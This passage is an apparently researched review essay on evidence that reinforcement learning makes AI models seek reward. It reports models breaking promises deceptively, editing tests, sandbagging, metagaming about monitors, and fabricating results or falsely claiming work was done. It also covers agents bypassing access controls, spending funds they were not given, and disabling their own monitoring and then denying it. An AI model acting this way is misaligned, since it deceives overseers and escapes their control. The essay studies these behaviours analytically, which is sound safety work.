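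The version that aimed to please users did worse. On three other sets of tasks, it sided slightly with the grader against users. The researchers attribute this to the training. When they asked this version directly what it optimised for, it named users 82% of the time, while the grader version named the grader 99% of the time. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader, so they were training against that tendency. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model cares more about the grader than about users. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence than the size of the gap in either one.

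### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from reinforcement learning that OpenAI ran to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every pair of parties, every style feature and both directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each other party grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between users, leadership and the EU law changed much less. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to everyone's wishes.

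The comparison doesn't rule out that the model had always slightly favoured the grader and simply got better at using what it had read. Such a model would also show a growing gap only when the grader was involved, because a model with no preference between pleasing users and pleasing the EU shows a gap near zero between those two however well it learns the documents. The gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but on a set of longer programming exercises the estimated probability that it had grown at all was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opposing party.

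The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. In the test, a model needs a supervisor's permission before it can edit a file. The supervisor gives permission only if the model promises never to use the editing tool, so the model can't complete the task without breaking its promise.

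The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. In one attempt at the first test, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against deception, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out.

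The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so these numbers don't show a false belief making an honest model lie. The documents about a grader that rewards results hardly changed its behaviour, while those about a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though they described a leadership that wanted the task done. A model like this would look honest whenever it guessed that a test was grading honesty, so honesty tests could be misleading.

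The promise test is also more serious than the style tests. Quotation marks don't harm the user, but a model that gives any weight to honesty has to act against that value to break a promise.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two further models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. This training increased the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These figures are for list comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties. Redwood's researchers had already formed the impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

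The gpt-oss-120b result is some of the most direct evidence that a model can learn more from exploiting graders than a set of tricks. The documents never mentioned the exploits, and a model with only a rote habit of editing test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists when it learns what a grader rewards. The result looks much more like a disposition to find out what the grader checks and satisfy it.

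It also complicates the evidence on emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat led to sabotage, but in another experiment, versions of these two models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and hardly misbehaved otherwise. If Redwood's models are similar, a model can become much more sensitive to its grader without acquiring a generally bad character, and tests for malice would miss the change.

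The Kimi result is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which Kimi has no special reason to care about. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. After this training, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat by editing the test file did so in only 2% of attempts on a separate task, no more than the original model. It still cheated in other ways, and got an impossible test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original.

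### How far to trust the gap

The most serious alternative explanation for the o3 result is that later checkpoints were more likely to remember the grader's preferences as they worked. All the checkpoints could recall these preferences when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while coding. In ten of the tests, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only attempts in which the model had correctly recalled someone's preference. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten tests, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual sample.

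In their reasoning, the models also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which almost never came up. The gap may therefore partly measure whose preferences a model considers, rather than whose it follows when it considers both. This doesn't make the result harmless, because a model that considers only the grader still acts like a reward-seeker in many situations. But the behavior might be easier to fix, since reminding the model what the user wants could be enough.

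Even recall seems to depend on a model's goal. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly named the EU law's preference every time after training on the EU documents alone, but only 27% of the time after training on both sets of documents. In some wrong answers, it recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's.

Perhaps "grader" is closer in meaning to programming than "user" or "leadership", so a model that thinks harder about code also thinks more about graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected to code, but they haven't run that experiment. They also had to revise the documents and the training method many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model may only mean that the setup needs more work. Repeated revision also creates some risk of tuning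 the method until it gives the expected answer, although Redwood's models were a fair test because Højmark's team had not made them.

A version of the experiment that took fewer resources put the conflicting preferences in the prompt and produced different results. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader's preferences, but the gaps did not consistently grow during training and often shrank. With GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, adding a short tag that hinted at a hidden task changed gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against it.

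Højmark and colleagues think later models suspect a test and try to work out what the testers want. They quote reasoning that fits this, and the GPT-5.5 result fits it too. But they object to the alternative to the document method partly because it doesn't show the rise they expected, even though it had passed its own check on models with planted preferences. They acknowledge that its results could also be flat because reward-seeking hadn't grown. Their explanation seems more likely, but the claim that o3 became more reward-seeking depends heavily on the document method, a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Neither method distinguishes a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

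### Metagaming during training and after release

Earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI studied what o3 wrote during the same stretch of training. The study covers metagaming, which is reasoning about how a situation is graded or overseen, beyond what the task says. A model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will catch a workaround, or if it follows an instruction because a monitor might detect a violation. The model doesn't have to be right about the oversight or decide whether it is in training, a test or ordinary use. Metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model could work out what the grader rewards and ignore it.

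During training, the model recognised alignment tests in a growing share of its attempts at them, rising from 2% to 20.6%. On difficult engineering tasks, the share of attempts in which it thought it was in an alignment test stayed at zero, but metagaming in general increased on both. In the test with falsified logs, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

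In another test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on, but not in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. The model also developed its own terms for oversight, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading.

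OpenAI then compared the last of these checkpoints with the o3 that it released after safety training. The results varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
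| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row came from the model becoming honest for good reasons or from it no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the third row, both metagaming and misconduct increased. Averaging tests like these would hide that safety training worked well on one and failed on another.

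Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of these cases showed the model recognising that it was in deployment. The two rates use different models and units, and they include only reasoning that a model wrote down and a filter caught. Still, both are far below the rates in alignment tests, which suggests that those tests are a poor guide to how often a model thinks about graders in everyday work.

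### Reward pursuit without much reward hacking

OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking "remained very low" across all the training environments during this period. This does not fit well with the simplest account of how grader errors lead to reward pursuit, in which the model gains reward from graders' mistakes and training then strengthens a general tendency to find out what graders check. This model rarely gained reward from mistakes in any way that OpenAI counted as a hack, but it still reasoned about reward more and more. The contrastive experiment used checkpoints from the same run, so the model's behaviour seems to have become more sensitive to graders too.

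One possible explanation is that thinking about the grader helps even when the grader rewards what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, without mentioning empty lists. The hidden tests include an empty list, and the user would want the function to handle it. A model that reasons about what the tests might check is more likely to handle that case, which helps it pass and gives the user a better function.

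This advantage could easily be larger than the one from rare exploits. In the earlier coding example, exploiting faulty tests added 0.1 reward per attempt, and the disposition to do so took about 5,400 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. If thinking about correct tests raises the chance of passing from 50% to 55%, it adds 0.05 reward per attempt, and a disposition to do it would take about 10,800 steps to rise by the same amount. If the only benefit of thinking about tests were an exploit that worked once in 200 attempts, it would add 0.005, and the rise would take about 108,000 steps. These numbers are invented, but they show how a run with very little reward hacking could still strengthen reasoning about reward.

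Alternatively, the graders' errors may have been too small to count as hacks. If a grader slightly overrates confident answers, a model that works out this bias scores a little higher on nearly every task. Or reasoning about reward may not have helped, and training may have strengthened it only because it happened to come before enough correct answers. Azarbal and Gillioz's experiment, in which training on honest answers made a model cheat more, makes this fairly plausible.

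OpenAI's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for prevention. If small grader errors are responsible, better graders should help. If thinking about the grader is useful even when the grader is right, a developer could fix every test and still train a model that pays close attention to reward. Fixing graders would still be worthwhile, because Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model shows that rewarding exploits can greatly strengthen this attention. But the results from o3 suggest that it can develop without large, obvious exploits.

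This weakens the link between the risk argument's selection claim and its reward-pursuit claim. If models can also come to pursue reward by succeeding at correctly graded tasks, then the risk argument depends less on showing that graders often err, and evidence that they rarely do is less reassuring than it sounds.

OpenAI found no sign of the malicious characters that appear in emergent misalignment. But in many of the alignment tests, the model either took misaligned actions more often as training went on or kept taking them at a similarly high rate. In one test, where the model can falsify the survey answers it gives to a safety board, the rate fluctuated and ended close to where it started.

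### A number that nobody asked for

The alignment tests contain elaborate stories that a model can interpret in many ways. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* replaces them with a simple conflict between the user's request and the reward. The user asks for an even number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt indicates that an odd number will be rewarded. The researchers counted how often the model gave an odd number.

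The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, across different wordings of the request. It stopped following the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", which suggests it wasn't just reacting to something conspicuous in the prompt. With "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint increasingly often as training went on. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure programming language made up of punctuation marks, which it decoded entirely in its reasoning.

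A model that had misunderstood the request should stop once corrected. The researchers told this model, in increasingly emphatic terms, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. It still sometimes followed the hint, even when the prompt made an audit almost certain. When they warned it that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes persuaded itself that this was a bluff and that "there is no actual human review."

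So confusion about the request is not a complete explanation, but the bluff shows how a model can keep a convenient belief about what its developers want. The experiment is also very artificial, since following the hint harms nobody and a model that gives the wrong number in a puzzle might not give up anything that matters.

The lower rate in the released o3 raises the same question as the metagaming results. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one reader suggested that capability training creates a drive towards reward, which safety training then removes or masks. Schoen broadly agreed and said the drive was "definitely not completely undone". He would bet that when the released model ignores the hint, it often does so because it recognises an alignment test, since it says this at length in its reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether that reasoning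 causes the good behaviour in this environment.

### Signs of the grader inside the network

Anthropic has examined its models' activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works, for thoughts about graders that the models don't write down. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, an automatic monitor of the activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026. These included episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

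Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers work with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, the probes showed that the model represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit. Over training, this difference grew and the model did more unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

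According to a summary of the same report by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation involved hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively looking to exploit the grading. These rates aren't comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, because they come from environments that Anthropic had singled out as risky.

The experiment that suppressed the representation is the most informative, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. The effect is less specific to this representation if an equally large change to an unrelated one would also lower the reward. A model could also use its representation of the grader to anticipate reasonable tests, as in the example of the empty list. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements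 of reward-seeking, which seems right. The results do show that if a model rarely mentions graders in its written reasoning, this is weak evidence that it isn't thinking about them.

### Turner's predictions

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that puts reward first. In December 2025 he set out what would prove him wrong, namely a credible published result in which a model trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

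1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. This came from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of models doing so.
3. The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns it, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

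The 87% rate of broken promises is above Turner's threshold, but it doesn't meet the first condition, because breaking the promise both completed the task and satisfied the grader. The 9% rate comes closer. In that case the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honest failure, so keeping the promise meant choosing reward over completing the task, and it avoided breaking the promise 91% of the time. A model that valued honesty would have done the same, though. The difference between the two rates shows that the belief about the grader mattered, but two honesty tests are not a varied set of tasks. The toy environment offers almost exactly the choice Turner describes, but only in one trivial task. On a wider set of tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in only 39% to 42% of attempts.

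The o3 results nearly meet the second condition. OpenAI was training the model to be more capable, and the documents that Højmark and colleagues added later contained no examples of models seeking reward. The toy environment didn't use the documents.

None of these results clearly meets the third condition. In tests where the o3 checkpoints could use a command line, they searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, but a model can find a script without changing it. Redwood's models did alter the tests that determined their reward, which comes closer to meeting the condition. But their training had rewarded this particular trick, and Turner could reasonably call it specification gaming.

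Turner's prediction therefore still stands, but its third condition makes it narrower than the dispute about reward pursuit. A model could choose every action because it expected the grader to approve, and give up any task for a better score, without ever tampering with the reward signal. That model would be a reward-seeker under Mallen and Shlegeris's definition, and even a reward optimizer under Turner's, but it would not count against his prediction. The contrastive experiment is evidence for a weaker form of reward pursuit that Turner never ruled out.

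Turner also made a second, stronger prediction, that reinforcement learning would not produce such a model without help from what the model had read about AI. To disprove it, researchers would need a result that meets the three conditions above. They would also have to reproduce that result in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are removed, or show in some other way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. None of these experiments included such a test. The late o3 checkpoint had clearly learned a good deal about AI safety. In OpenAI's tests, it mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and used "Redwood" to refer to almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

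## Evidence from released models and reported incidents

Most of the experiments on motive used unreleased checkpoints or models that researchers had trained to cheat. Released models also game tasks, and outsiders can test them. But outsiders can rarely change a model's beliefs about graders by retraining it, so they have to infer its motive from behaviour that often has a simpler explanation than reward-seeking. Training rewards finished tasks, so it may have taught models to finish tasks by any available means without making them want the reward.

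### Eight tasks that models can game

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for specification gaming in eight settings. A habit of finishing tasks would explain the gaming in only half of these settings (the table combines the easy and hard programming problems).

| Setting | What counts as gaming | Would a habit of finishing tasks explain it? |
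|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file describing the task is empty | Yes |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota | Yes |
| Programming, easy and hard | Submitting code that passes every test, including a wrong one | Yes |
| Customer service | Withholding the link to a rating page more often from angry customers than from friendly ones | No, sending the link is part of the task |
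| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant | No |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly | No |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Choosing a misaligned action with a high reward over an aligned one without it | No |

Every model gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. On average, models gamed most often in the easy programming problems, the sales task and the questions with a revealed score. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the companies' current models.

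The questions with a revealed score pose a small version of the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer. A model can finish the question just as easily with the right answer, so a habit of finishing doesn't explain why it picks the wrong one. But it might take the remark about the score as a hint about what the user wants. The researchers partly tested for such misunderstandings by telling models in each setting not to use the exploit. Across the eight settings, this didn't eliminate gaming, but it reduced it in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed anyway.

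The customer service result is harder to interpret because angry customers differ from friendly ones in more than the rating they are likely to give. The model has to put the link in its final message, but the conversation stops after ten messages, so a long argument might end before the model sends the link. The email comparison is easier to interpret because only the product changes. But a model may hide the email to stay in use rather than to get a high rating, which would make it a different kind of fitness-seeker.

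The best evidence about training comes from four pairs of openly available models. The later model in each pair is the earlier one after more training, mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed 32% to 170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in coding settings. The selection claim would predict this pattern if the coding tasks used in training had exploitable tests. Some of the increase may just reflect competence, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell how much of the gaming in the companies' leading models comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training teaches.

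The researchers also varied how long models could think. More thinking should reduce gaming if it is a reflex that a model can catch, and increase it if it is planned. All six models in this test gamed more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But both Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. So gaming may be more reflexive in some models and more planned in others.

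Giving models permission to skip tasks is more informative. In the data-entry task, the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, and gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. The prompt also described a check that every task had an answer, so a model that skipped one was apparently forfeiting the score. This is some evidence against a strong wish for reward, unless the models assumed that the permission changed how they would be graded. A better experiment would state how skipping affects the score and vary that effect. A reward-seeker would invent answers when skipping lowered its score and stop when it didn't, while a model that habitually fills every gap would be less affected.

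Researchers can also study why models game tasks by checking whether the models know what the grader will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which models visibly cheated only once they could also predict, to a measurable degree, what a flawed evaluator would accept. This is evidence that the models weren't only repeating rote tricks, at least in that environment. It doesn't show that they wanted reward, because a model that only wants to finish the task also benefits from knowing what will pass.

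### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while trying to estimate the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it published no percentage.

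METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and at over 270 hours if they count as successes, which is more than its tasks can reliably measure. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

In some cases the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A memorised trick isn't enough for this, because the model has to find out how the particular task is checked. But a model also has to pass the hidden tests to finish these tasks, so a strong habit of finishing would lead it to search for them too. Researchers could try convincing the model that nobody will run the hidden tests and that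 a person will judge the program by reading it. A reward-seeker should then stop looking for the tests, while a model that searches for them out of habit would continue.

METR found it partly reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI can catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

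Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Either the model notices tests less often, or it notices them without writing that down.

In its safety report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated and mentions "fabricating research results". A habit of finishing tasks does not explain fabricated results well, because fabrication only makes the research look finished.

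### Work that only looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt describes many cases of this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.6 often stopped early and claimed to be done. He once asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, meaning able to handle several operations at once, so that he could interrupt it. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It called this an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed.

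He tried to fix this by not letting the model exit until it said it had completed the task thoroughly and gone through a checklist, but it sometimes said so when it hadn't. Opus 4.6 left less work undone but cheated more brazenly, although he had also started giving it harder tasks. It cheated well over half the time on some of these.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it resembles reward-seeking, except that the model pursues the appearance of having done the task well. He also thinks much of the behaviour comes from a messy mix of drives and habits that scored well in training. He mainly blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If a grader is more likely to notice a failed attempt at the hard part than a missing one, training rewards leaving the hard part out. He also suspects that training rewarded finishing early, perhaps because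 it penalised length or cut off attempts that reached a length limit.

This is close to Mallen and Shlegeris's third family of motives, and it fits the evidence at least as well as a single desire for reward. The models also seem sensitive to who is judging them. When an AI reviewer told a model that it had left something out, the model often made excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. When a human hinted at the omission, the model was much more likely to fix it. A reward-seeker would do this if it expected the human's opinion to count for more, but a model could also have learned separate habits for dealing with people and with AI reviewers. One way to test this is to convince the model that the AI reviewer sets the score and that the human's comments don't affect it. A reward-seeker should then start fixing the omissions the reviewer points out.

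Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work, and he uses AIs in unusual ways, often running them unattended for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. In some cases he can't tell misalignment from incompetence. He gives a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. Those tasks include much of the safety research that companies hope to hand over to AIs.

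An appendix to the essay, written mostly by Mallen, describes how such a kludge could turn into something more dangerous. Companies may try to fix it by training models on real use. This could favour models that plan further ahead, as could the late corrections of scores that Cotra described. Inoculation prompting would also be harder, because the model would already have answered the user's real prompt without the extra sentence.

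### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI's agents have often had the opposite problem of not stopping when they should. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something it needed with money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do this, then went ahead. The second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

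Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares earlier behaviour of this kind to the genie. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he calls it "the most classic alignment failure of all" when a model breaks restrictions to complete a task in a way the user obviously wouldn't want. The comparison seems fair for these two agents, since they could describe the objection to what they were doing and did it anyway.

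A habit of finishing tasks explains both cases well, but so does a desire for reward, because a grader would normally reward a finished task. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by offering an agent full marks for reporting that it can't continue without permission. An agent that wanted reward should make the report if it believed the offer, whereas one with a strong habit of finishing might still try to get around the obstacle.

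The hospital case is better evidence for the selection claim. OpenAI says an automated grader "marked some responses incorrect and others correct", so it did not consistently penalise the intrusion. Forlini also quotes Bengio on a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio says there is reason to believe that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating because the scoring program didn't detect it. OpenAI has since improved its grading and no longer gives models access to the live internet in training or evaluation. But replacing human graders with AI creates other problems. In the most recent of the 19 cases, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

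Two cases from October look more like resistance to oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that had been told not to send messages while searching a chat history. It took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task when it should stop, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

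Over-persistence explains quite well why the agent removed the monitor, because the reference version didn't have one. It doesn't explain the false denial, which didn't help complete the task. The agent may have wanted its work to look good, expected a penalty for telling the truth, or been mistaken about what it had done. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. A useful comparison would have agents move programs that contain either a safety monitor or an equally inconvenient component, such as a usage counter. If the agents remove both equally often, there is no need to assume that they object to monitoring. If they remove the monitor more often, researchers could tell them that the grader checks whether the monitor still works, in which case a reward-seeker would leave it in place.

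These cases matter for the risk argument even if over-persistence explains all of them. An agent that takes money or access to finish a job is acquiring resources, which premise 5 predicts models with goals of their own will do. The agent with the wallet had no use for the money after finishing its job, so its motive ended there. But if someone asks such an agent to run a business for a year, the same habit could lead it to acquire much more and resist interruption for much longer. The long-term goal would then come from the user, so the model wouldn't need to want reward or to have learned an ambitious goal in training.

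### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it discovered many of them only months after they happened. Few of them concern the products people use. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the six cases it disclosed in September were the first under a new framework. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all six occurred during training or evaluation and involved unreleased models. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar opportunities its agents had and didn't take.

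Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a more systematic search. The paper covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, but four in 481 million is not a rate of misconduct, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign that Claude could have reached an outside system. The motive is also unclear, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it may have believed them.

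Companies also rarely publish what their training rewarded, which is information needed to judge whether training reinforced a habit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists several irregularities that Anthropic disclosed, including that it exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders and trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Pressure from graders makes written reasoning an even weaker guide to whether a model is thinking about reward.

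No one has a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6 that went through the same training with better graders, so it is hard to say what the grading errors caused. The four pairs of open models are the nearest substitute, but the later model in each pair differs from the earlier one in ability as well as in what training rewarded.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) makes the same point about the alignment benchmarks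 that companies publish, since training may have taught models to game them.

### Why limited capability is more reassuring than alignment training

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Together the four claims could justify the stronger one if they are reasonably independent. But if models behaved well whenever they suspected a test, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

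Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions.

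Putting more weight on capability makes sense given how little anyone knows about models' motives. If a model can't carry out a takeover, it doesn't matter much for now whether it has bad habits, wants reward or is scheming. Good conduct is reassuring only if it would continue when the model had a real chance to gain something by misbehaving. A model can also hide abilities by doing badly on purpose, but it would have to do so consistently across many tests and in everyday work, where companies try hard to get the best out of it.

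This reassurance weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a more thorough assessment with access to a lot of private data, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up its own development.
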